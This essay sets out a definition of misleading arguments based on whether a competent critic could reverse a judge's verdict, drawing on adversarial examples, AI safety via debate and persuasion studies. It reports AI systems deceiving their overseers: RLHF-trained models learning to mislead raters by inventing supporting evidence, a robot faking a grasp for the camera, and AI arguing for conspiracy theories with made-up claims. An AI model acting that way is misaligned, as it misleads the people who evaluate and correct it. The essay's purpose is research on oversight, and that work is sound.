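# Misleading arguments defined by what a competent critic could expose

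## Why a definition is needed when no right answer is known

A misleading argument is ordinarily one that leads a person to a false conclusion. This definition works well when somebody knows the correct answer. A teacher with the answer key, for example, can tell which student's explanation misled the class. But people also argue about questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as whether a long plan is sound or whether a proof of several thousand pages has a gap. One person may well mislead another about such a question, but it is unclear what it would mean to call the argument misleading or how anyone could show that it was. One proposal, from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), defines a misleading argument without mentioning the correct answer. Under this proposal, an argument misleads a person if a competent critic could have brought that same person to a different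 conclusion.

The judge is the person or AI model who hears arguments and gives a verdict. The verdict is the judge's answer after hearing a given set of statements, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same question depending on what they have heard. The critic is whoever tries to show the judge what is wrong with an argument.

### Adversarial examples and the correct label

Machine learning has a precise notion of an input that fools, and it shows exactly where the correct answer comes in. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for instance photographs into kinds of animal. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has chosen in order to make a classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard demonstration. They took a photograph of a panda and shifted its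 pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. To a person the picture looked the same, but the network now classified it as a gibbon. Their recipe for the shift fits on one line:

change to the image = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's internal settings. J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and ε sets the size of the step. The formula requires the correct label y, because without it an attacker does not know which answer to push the network away from.

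Researchers call the correct label the ground truth. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) represents it as a function that gives the true class of each input, and interprets that function as how a human would classify the data. This works when a classifier mislabels a picture of a panda, but it fails when the one being fooled is human. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to fool people with altered pictures flashed on a screen for about 63 milliseconds. They pointed out that if an adversarial example were defined as an input on which the answer differs from human judgment, nobody could make one for humans. The definition has to depend on mistakes instead, and that requires a right answer that holds whatever a hurried person says, as there is for whether a number is prime. They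 had no such standard for pictures, so they assumed that the label people had given the unaltered picture remained correct for the altered version.

Other researchers have chosen different definitions. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody sorted the definitions in use by what each compares the classifier's answer with. Below, x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, h is the classifier's answer and c is the ground truth.

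| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Correct label required |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | None |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | That of the original input |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | That of the altered input |

Diochnos and his co-authors favour the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that the classifier got the altered input wrong. But applying it requires knowing the altered input's true label, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that usually nobody does. The prediction-change definition avoids this problem, since checking whether the answer changed doesn't require the true label. However, a changed answer is guaranteed to be wrong only if the classifier was right to begin with and the alteration did not change the true label. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) notes that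 an attacker who does not know the true label may accidentally change the classifier's answer from wrong to right.

An argument is rarely a slightly altered copy of an earlier, harmless one, so the closest analogue is the "unrestricted" adversarial example. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines this as any image on which the classifier disagrees with an oracle, meaning a source of correct labels. But an image the attacker builds from scratch does not come with a label, and *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) notes that this makes it hard to determine that the classifier's answer is incorrect. One way to avoid the difficulty is to use only easy questions. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that admits only unambiguous inputs, with the task of telling birds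 from bicycles. *SCOOTER* (2025) includes the restriction in its definition by assuming that the original image has exactly one correct label.

### A question without a label

Suppose an official must decide whether a city's 200-page plan for a new transit system is sound. An adviser argues for the plan for ten minutes, and the official judges it sound. Did the adviser mislead her?

The definitions from machine learning only partly carry over. The adviser's talk does not alter the plan, so the right answer is the same before and after it. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions therefore give the same condition here, that the adviser misled the official if the official's verdict differs from the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. We can still check for prediction change by asking the official whether she changed her mind, but good arguments change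 minds too. If she was wrongly opposed to the plan and the talk won her over, it corrected her mistake. An argument that strengthens a mistaken view changes no verdict, though most people would still call it misleading.

As a substitute for the label, the city could build the system and wait. That takes years, the result arrives after the decision, and a sound plan can still fail through bad luck. The city could instead ask a panel of experts, which is sensible for many questions. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on what AI developers would have to learn about people, lists several reasons why human answers can be unreliable. People have biases. A question may need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. It may also need more thinking than a person can do in the time available, as in the essay's example of designing the best transit system. Experts also reach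 their verdict after hearing arguments, so somebody may have misled them too.

There can still be a fact about whether the plan is sound. The essay maintains that the concept of a right answer can be meaningful even where a human cannot provide one. The statement "the adviser led her to the wrong answer" may therefore be true even though nobody can check it.

### What training on approval rewards

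AI developers face this difficulty in practice because many systems learn from human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a system's outputs or choose between them, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and the developers adjust the system so that its outputs score highly with the second model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which contractors watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip "in which better things happen". They were instructed to decide only on events they had witnessed in the clip.

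When a model is trained on human judgments, the reward depends on what the rater saw, so behaviour that looks right to the rater earns the same reward as behaviour that is right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprises from machine learning, describes a robot trained this way that learned to place its claw between the camera and an object, so that it appeared on screen to grasp the object when it had not.

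The same thing can happen with written arguments, even if nobody intends it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that humans say are best. Training rewards whatever persuades the rater, whether or not it is right, so if a shaky but fluent case for the transit plan wins approval, such cases become more common.

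Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect by separating three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic score that training maximises. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it had written. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model learned, among other things, to select or invent supporting evidence for its answer.

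The models were small by current standards and the raters had limited time, so the exact figures matter less than how the researchers obtained them. The researchers could count wrong answers because they had chosen tasks with labels. Readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers about the stories, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests on average. Without those labels, a developer would have had only the approval figures and would have concluded from them that the training had worked.

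### Debate and consultancy

One response is to give the judge some help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game between two arguers, whom they call agents. In its simplest form the game has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a limit.
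4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

Zero-sum means whatever one side gains, the other loses. If one agent's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, its opponent's falls from 50 to 30. The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to pick the agent who said "the most useful true thing".

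The same paper gives a small example of the game. Someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because of the weather. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. The judge might have felt quite sure at each stage, having forgotten about the passport at first and then not knowing about the faster service. For something as large as a 200-page plan, the agents can show the judge small parts of the document, so a critic may need to show the official only one bad page.

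A zero-sum game makes up for the lack of a definition of honesty by giving each agent a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues point out that, because they have no such definition in advance, two agents both rewarded for honesty could collude on a consistent set of lies. No agent in their game is rewarded for fooling the human, and they write that they are glad of this partly because "we do not know what that means a priori". The scheme depends instead on the claim that lying to a human judge is harder than refuting the lie.

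Measuring what an opponent contributes requires a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call theirs consultancy. The judge sees two possible answers, one of them correct, and talks with a single adviser, the consultant, who is randomly assigned an answer to defend and so argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge can ask questions and ends the session when ready. In the matching debates, two experts defend the two answers against each other. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal. A judge in consultancy can doubt the consultant, but nobody in the conversation both knows the material and has a reason to point out what the consultant left out. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of training on approval, where a human also has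 to rate an expert who may be unreliable.

### What a critic could bring the same person to see

In the transit plan example, suppose that after the adviser's talk a critic shows the official that the passenger forecast on page 143 counts the same commuters twice, and she changes her verdict to "unsound". Anyone in the room can see that the official, who is the judge here, changed her verdict after hearing the criticism, even if no one knows the right answer.

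The proposal uses that reversal in place of a label. The classifier definitions that require a label compare an answer with the ground truth. The new definition compares the judge's verdict after hearing only the argument with the verdict she would reach after also hearing a capable critic. Both verdicts come from the same judge, so people can be fooled in this sense even if no standard higher than human judgment is available. The comparison also differs from prediction change, which uses the judge's opinion before the argument as the baseline and so counts every successful argument as an attack. The new definition ignores that earlier opinion, so an argument that moves her from a mistaken view to a sound one is not misleading, provided that no critic could talk her out of the new view.

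An argument can be misleading even if no critic ever responds to it, as long as a competent critic could have exposed the problem. If the adviser speaks to the official alone and nobody ever opens the plan at page 143, the talk was still misleading, because a critic who opened it there would have changed her mind. Since the critic may be imaginary, a usable definition has to specify how much the critic may know and whether the critic gets a single reply or a full exchange in which the adviser can answer back. It must also specify whether the official gets extra time or help in weighing what she hears.

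## The definition stated exactly

The definition takes two forms, depending on whether the critic gets a single reply or a full exchange. J(x) is the judge's verdict after hearing only argument x, and J(x, y) is the verdict after hearing x and then the critic's reply y.

One-reply test: x is misleading if there is some reply y for which J(x, y) ≠ J(x).

Under the final-verdict test, an argument x is misleading if J(x) ≠ V. Here J(x) is the judge's verdict after hearing x, and V is the final verdict the judge reaches when both sides argue as well as they can until neither can change the outcome.

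In the transit example, x is the adviser's ten-minute talk and J(x) is "sound". The critic's remark about page 143 changes the verdict to "unsound", so the talk is misleading under the one-reply test. Under the final-verdict test, the adviser may reply, and might explain that the forecast counts each commuter twice because it measures trips and most people travel both ways. If that satisfies the official and the critic has nothing to add, V is "sound" and the talk is not misleading.

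### What "as well as they can" means

Logicians express best play with two symbols, ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". Irving and colleagues describe a debate of two statements with the formula

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here q is a yes-or-no question and H is the judge. Alice wants the judge to say yes, and Bob wants a no. Alice wins if she can make a statement x such that the judge still says yes whatever reply y Bob gives. Otherwise Bob wins, because for any statement she makes he has a reply that gets the judge to say no.

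A longer debate adds more alternating symbols. With four statements, the formula is true if there is an opening such that, for every objection, there is an answer such that, for every further objection, the judge says yes. The order matters, just as "for every lock there is a key" differs from "there is a key that opens every lock". Alice can choose her answer after hearing the objection, so she needs an answer to each objection rather than a single answer that meets them all.

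Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use the same alternation to define a debate as working when the honest side can force the correct outcome whatever the other side does. Their definition requires the forced answer to be correct, whereas V in the final-verdict test is whatever answer one side can force, right or wrong. They also show that if one side cannot force its answer, the other side can. V therefore exists whenever the judge chooses between two answers, always responds the same way to the same statements, and hears a fixed number of them in a fixed order.

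If replies can be of any length, an argument that passes the one-reply test also passes the final-verdict test. If no reply, however long, would change the verdict that an argument x produces, a defender could open with x and stay silent, and the judge would keep that verdict through any amount of criticism. If replies must be short, an argument can pass the one-reply test and fail the final-verdict test, because a critic may need several statements to explain a flaw that no single statement could convey. More importantly, an argument can fail the one-reply test and still pass the final-verdict test.

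### The vacation example

The vacation debate between Alice and Bob shows how this happens. Suppose that somebody asks the judge for a verdict after each statement and that Alice has no further objection after the fourth.

| Statement | Verdict afterwards | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Alaska | Alaska, for lack of an alternative | Suggest somewhere better |
| Bob: Bali | Bali, which sounds warmer | Raise the passport problem |
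| Alice: The passport will not arrive in time | Alaska | Mention the expedited service |
| Bob: The expedited service takes only two weeks | Bali | Nothing, so Alice resigns |

Bob's case for Bali is misleading under the one-reply test, because Alice's remark about the passport changes the verdict to Alaska. It is not misleading under the final-verdict test, because the final verdict is Bali, the same verdict that Bob's case produced on its own. The final-verdict test seems right here, because Bob only failed to answer an objection that nobody had yet raised and that had a good answer. Under the one-reply test, an honest speaker would have to anticipate every objection that could temporarily change the verdict.

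Alice's remark about the passport, however, is misleading under both tests. It changed the judge's verdict to Alaska, and Bob's answer changed it back to Bali, which is the final verdict. A critic's objection is also an argument, so it can mislead too.

The result depends on where the debate stops. Because the judge may feel sure too early, Irving and colleagues stop the debate only when the other agent resigns because it does not believe another statement could change the judge's mind. An agent may also resign too early, so the definition needs a slightly stricter condition, that the other side cannot change the judge's mind, whether or not it believes it can. Some debates may never reach this point, because each new statement changes the judge's mind again.

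Researchers who study argument formally call this pattern reinstatement. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* describes it as a case where argument B defeats argument A, but A is justified again if a justified argument C defeats B. Here A is the argument for Bali, B is the passport objection, and C is the reply about the expedited service. Formal systems can settle such disputes with a game much like debate. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes one in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent, and the system accepts the argument exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy. Fixed rules determine which arguments attack which, so no judge has to be convinced. In the final-verdict test, by contrast, an objection counts only if it sways the person who hears it.

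### What any version must fix

Neither test gives a result until somebody specifies the person, the critic, the time and computation available, who speaks last, and how likely a reversal must be.

The person matters because a reply that changes one official's mind may not change another's. The same talk could mislead the official but not an engineer, who might have noticed the double counting herself. J therefore has to describe a particular judge or a stated group of judges. Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges may be better than one judge, partly because people tend to evaluate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. But if a majority vote replaces the official's own verdict, the tests no longer show whether the talk misled her.

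The available replies depend on the critic's knowledge and ability. A critic who has only the plan can find page 143, while one who has also counted passengers at the stations could find errors that the plan does not reveal. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may lie in ways that he cannot refute. If Bob were the critic, those lies would pass both tests.

Time limits apply to the judge and the critic separately. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues gave their judges at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, as they report in *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge may, in principle, need to read very little. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary steps,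 the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step Bob named and three to check it. But Bob has to find the error among the million steps, and a critic with limited computation may not find it.

The critic always speaks last in the one-reply test. In a full exchange with a fixed number of statements, either side may speak last, which can be an advantage. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents took turns revealing a total of four pixels from a handwritten digit to a classifier that acted as the judge. The dishonest agent did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The honest agent won 51.0 per cent of games when it moved first and 68.4 per cent when it moved last. Irving and colleagues suggest running each debate twice with the order reversed, or having both sides make their statements at the same time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker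 AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous statements because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour the second speaker.

Finally, real judges are inconsistent. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, models a human judge as giving each possible answer with some probability. Suppose the official would say "sound" 60 per cent of the time after the adviser's talk. If we asked her twice and she didn't remember the first time, her answers would differ 48 per cent of the time, even with no critic involved. A single change of verdict is therefore weak evidence that the critic's reply caused it.

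A version of the definition also has to specify how large a change counts. A reply that lowers the chance of "sound" from 52 to 48 per cent changes the more likely verdict but barely affects the official. A reply that lowers it from 95 to 55 per cent affects the official far more but leaves "sound" as the more likely verdict. Carro and colleagues record the judge's answer and confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the debate, which makes both kinds of change visible. The definition must also specify whether a move from "sound" to "I cannot tell" counts. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If "I cannot tell" is an allowed verdict, a critic can show that the adviser's talk was misleading without showing that the plan is unsound.

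A complete definition might therefore call the adviser's talk misleading if a critic debating a defender would lead officials like this one to a verdict other than "sound" in at least two thirds of cases. Both debaters have studied the plan for a week, and each makes five statements of at most 100 words. The critic speaks last in half of the debates and the defender in the other half, and the officials have an hour to decide. Someone else could reasonably choose different numbers and get a different result for the same talk.

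### Misleading, persuasive, false and insincere

An argument is persuasive if it brings the judge to the verdict the speaker wants. Bob's remark about the expedited passport service was persuasive but not misleading. Whether an argument is misleading depends on how further argument would affect the verdict.

As stated, though, both tests count some irrelevant remarks as misleading. Suppose the final verdict on the plan, V, is "sound", and an official who already thinks it unsound hears an adviser say "good morning". Her verdict after the greeting is still "unsound", which differs from V, so the greeting counts as misleading. It also counts under the one-reply test, because a good defence of the plan would change her mind. The definition should therefore also require that the argument contributed to the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*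 (2008) describes a similar condition for deceiving people by keeping them in a false belief: without the deceiver's act, they would have given up the belief, or been more likely to. Here, the judge would have to be more likely to reach the verdict with the argument than without it. This excludes the greeting but still covers an argument that strengthens a mistaken view.

A false statement need not mislead. If the adviser gets the colour of the trains wrong, a critic can correct her and the official will still think the plan sound. A true statement can still mislead if it is selective. In an example from the same encyclopedia, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, and John concludes that she has not seen him. In fact, she had a date with him the night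 before. A critic who knew about the date could reverse John's conclusion by mentioning it, and Mary would have no good answer, so her reply is misleading under both tests.

Barnes and colleagues found a more elaborate form of selective truth in debates about physics problems. The dishonest debater often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. The honest debater seemed to do worse when limited to attacking the framework than when offering a constructive argument. Any version of the definition should therefore let the critic reply with a better account of the whole problem, as well as with objections to particular sentences.

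Neither test depends on whether the speaker sincerely believes what they say. The encyclopedia gives the example of Steffi, who mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Some philosophers say that she has deceived him. Many others hold that deceiving must be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. The definition here fits that broader use. A critic with the programme could change Paul's mind, so Steffi misled him, although she was honest and may not have been at fault.

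Insincere statements can also be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta believes that his comrade Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he tells his guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Whether Ibbieta's lie counts as misleading depends on what the critic and the defender know. A critic who knew only what Ibbieta knew would reveal that he believed Gris to be with his cousins, and the guards would probably search there instead. If the defender knew no more than that, the final verdict would also be wrong, and the true statement would count as misleading. A critic who had been to the cemetery would have known that the guards' verdict was right, and a defender who had been there could have restored that verdict if anyone else had made the guards doubt it.

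### A bad argument for a correct conclusion

Suppose the transit plan is sound, but the adviser's only argument is that a neighbouring city built a similar system under budget. The critic points out that that city stayed under budget by cancelling half its lines. This removes the adviser's reason for thinking the plan sound but does not show that the plan is unsound, so ideally exposing the flaw should not reverse the verdict.

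In philosophy, a defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief, whether or not the belief is true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, someone looks at a widget, judges it to be blue, and then comes to believe that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

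An official who has heard only one reason for the plan may well change her verdict when that reason fails. The adviser's talk would then be misleading under the one-reply test. It would not be misleading under the final-verdict test, because V depends on the best arguments for the plan, and a capable defender would cite the passenger counts or the engineering studies. If these persuade the official and survive criticism, V is "sound", the same verdict that the adviser's bad argument produced.

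This result depends on letting the defender replace the bad argument with a better one, which the debate game does not allow. In the vacation example, Irving and colleagues say that Alice should lose if she answers Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They hold that agents who switch arguments admit defeat, and that exposing a flaw in one opposing argument is enough to win. Their rule suits fully trained agents, which they assume use the best arguments available from the start. We cannot assume that about the adviser. Under their rule, her side would lose the debate even though the plan is sound.

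### Testing the reasons as well

The final-verdict test gives the right result about the plan, but the official still falsely believes that the neighbouring city's experience supports it. She may rely on the same comparison when the next plan arrives.

The note *Pollock's undercutters and rebutters* describes the philosopher John Pollock's terms for two ways to attack an argument. A rebutter is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutter, such as the critic's remark about the cancelled lines, attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. A test based on the judge's verdict detects an undercutter only if losing the reason changes that verdict.

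Under a test on reasons, the judge would decide separately whether the neighbouring city's experience supports the plan. The official thinks it does after hearing the adviser's talk, but changes her mind after a full exchange because nobody can defend the comparison. The talk therefore misled her about the reason, though not about the plan. Barnes and colleagues used a similar procedure, in which the judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. This focuses the decision on a particular step. The original debate game also leaves some room for such a test, since both agents may give the same answer. Bob could agree that the plan is sound and still win by showing that Alice's reason for it is worthless.

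Judges sometimes reach correct verdicts without good reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined the reasoning behind AI judges' verdicts on other models' solutions. They flagged between 30 and 75 per cent of one weak judge's correct rejections as "lucky", because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. A test based only on verdicts would treat these rejections the same as justified ones.

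Testing reasons would let very few arguments pass if a single weak step made the whole argument misleading, because almost any long argument contains one. Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem with arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, each of which can be attacked separately. They suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. It would also help to count a weak step only if the official would have reached a different verdict had the adviser left it out. A wrong figure in a footnote would then rarely matter, but the comparison with the neighbouring city would, because it was the official's only reason.

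## Whether a skilled speaker can reverse any verdict

Suppose the transit plan is sound and the adviser has accurately explained why. A critic then tells the official that the forecast on page 143 counts the same commuters twice. This time the claim is false, but the official has no time to check it and changes her verdict to "unsound". The adviser's accurate explanation counts as misleading under the one-reply test, because a reply reversed the verdict the official had reached from it.

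The main objection to the definition generalises from this case:

1. Whatever argument a judge has heard, a good enough speaker could reverse the judge's verdict with a reply.
2. The one-reply test calls an argument misleading if some reply would reverse the verdict.
3. So the one-reply test calls every argument misleading.

If a good enough speaker can always reverse the verdict, the test is useless, because it puts a careful proof and a confidence trick in the same category. This argument is valid, and its premise about the test only restates the definition, so anyone who wants to keep the test must either deny that a speaker can always reverse the verdict or change the test, for example by letting the adviser answer the critic, as the final-verdict test does.

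No experiment could fully settle whether a skilled enough speaker can reverse any verdict, because when one persuader fails, a better one might still have succeeded with a reply nobody has thought of. But researchers can measure how often capable persuaders reverse verdicts, which is more relevant to a definition that refers to a competent critic.

### The sophists and Carneades

The sophists, who taught rhetoric in Greece in the fifth century BC, came close to claiming that they could reverse any verdict. In a report included in the fragment collection *Protagoras*, the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius credits Protagoras, the best-known sophist, with being the first to hold that people can argue either side of any question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras (fl. 5th c. B.C.E.)*, he also claimed that he could make the weaker argument appear the stronger.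 Aristotle records that phrase in a list of sophists' fallacies, and *Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* (2002) notes that scholars disagree about its original meaning. If the weaker argument only appears stronger, the other argument is still better, and a critic may be able to show that.

The *Dissoi Logoi* ("contrasting arguments"), an anonymous treatise from about 425 BC, first argues that good and bad are the same thing, because one event can be good for some and bad for others. The gods' victory over the Giants, for example, was good for the gods and bad for the Giants. The treatise then argues, in the first person, that good and bad are different. It says that someone who thinks they are the same would be stuck if asked whether he had ever done his parents any good. If he says yes, then on his own view he has also done them harm. The treatise shows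 that one writer can argue both sides, but not that a reader who had accepted one side would then accept the other.

The most famous performance of this kind, which may not have happened, is set in Rome in 155 BC. Athens had sent three philosophers, including Carneades, the head of the school Plato founded, to ask the Roman senate to lift a fine. Lactantius, in *The Divine Institutes*, relates that Carneades praised justice at length before Galba and Cato, two leading orators, and overthrew his own argument the next day, claiming that people make laws for their own advantage. Plutarch, in *Carneades Visit to Rome from Life of Cato the Elder*, describes Cato urging the senate to send the philosophers home because they "could easily persuade the people to what they pleased". The objection shares Cato's premise that a good enough speaker can reverse any verdict.

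The episode is weak evidence for that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) notes that all the sources are much later and that scholars have doubted every part of the story, including whether Carneades gave the speeches. Lactantius wrote more than four centuries afterwards and drew on a work by Cicero that survives only in part. Plutarch's account of the visit does not mention the two speeches, and neither writer says how many listeners changed their minds.

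Even if the story is true, it has two possible explanations. Cato blamed the speakers' skill, but Lactantius thought justice was easy to overthrow because the philosophers who defended it did not understand it. He adds that Carneades had collected the arguments for justice only to refute them. If Lactantius was right, the one-reply test gives a reasonable result, since the speech for justice was weak and the speech against it exposed this. If Cato was right, the reversal shows only that Carneades was a good speaker.

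### How often one conversation changes a view

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best could win £1,000.

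| Human persuaders | Gain in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

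The share of people who changed sides is the most useful figure for assessing the objection. Among those who initially opposed a stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI was the strongest persuader, yet it failed to win over about half of the people who initially disagreed with it, even though nobody was there to defend their original view. The debaters had also picked the ten stances they expected to argue most persuasively. Since persuaders always argued for these stances, the experiments do not show whether the AI could have talked the same people out of them.

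These figures may still understate how much a critic could change the official's verdict. She formed hers after a ten-minute talk, while many people in the experiments had probably held their views for years. A critic could also talk to her more than once. But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

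The results also suggest that persuasion depends heavily on how much a speaker says. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. If people change their minds because they hear many apparent facts, a critic who invents facts might reverse a good verdict as easily as an honest critic reverses a bad one.

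### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory, and the difference between the two changes was small enough to be due to chance. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9.

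One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation in the same sitting rebutted the false claims.

The average changes were similar, but large changes were more common among people who heard the case against the theory. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. After the model had argued for a theory, correcting its false claims brought belief to 5.8 points below where it had started, but in the fourth experiment, correcting the false claims a model had made against a theory left most people's new disbelief in place.

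This is encouraging, but the second conversation only corrected false claims. It never made a new case for the conspiracy, so it does not show whether a dishonest critic could have undone the effect of a good argument. The researchers also told participants when the model had misled them, which an ordinary critic could claim but might struggle to prove.

The result also depended on whether the model had to be accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. One reason is that the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to support as it laid out the facts. Limiting critics to true statements would therefore prevent some unfair reversals of good arguments, although somebody would have to check the statements. It would not prevent all of them,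 because the model could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as Mary did when John asked about Valentino.

### Rhetorical devices in a debate

In those experiments, nobody argued against the persuader during the conversation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical devices affect verdicts when both sides speak. They had language models write 68 debates based on four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers had thought them guilty. Both sides described the case, argued and gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story.

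The researchers tested four devices: anchoring (using early information to shape later judgments), extra length, fallacious reasoning and technical jargon. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, because each device appeared in two versions on each side. The final sample included 369 people, who each read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used a device and how often they chose it when its opponent used one. If a plain debate split people evenly, a device would raise a side's share from 50 per cent to about 59. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically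 significant alone. The study is therefore evidence that the devices work as a group, but it does not show which ones work.

The 8.6-point figure is probably higher than the same devices would produce without selection, because the people in the study saw only devices that had already worked on an AI model. Six models judged each altered debate first, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version.

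The opponents also had no chance to respond. The researchers added a device to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out the jargon or bad reasoning. A real opponent could have done so, and there is some evidence that it would have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a device chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. However, Liu and colleagues asked about this after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

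The verdicts may also have been unusually easy to shift. People were right about half the time overall, which is close to guessing between two suspects. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap. Each story kept the same order in all its debates, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder.

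### Why an asymmetry might be enough

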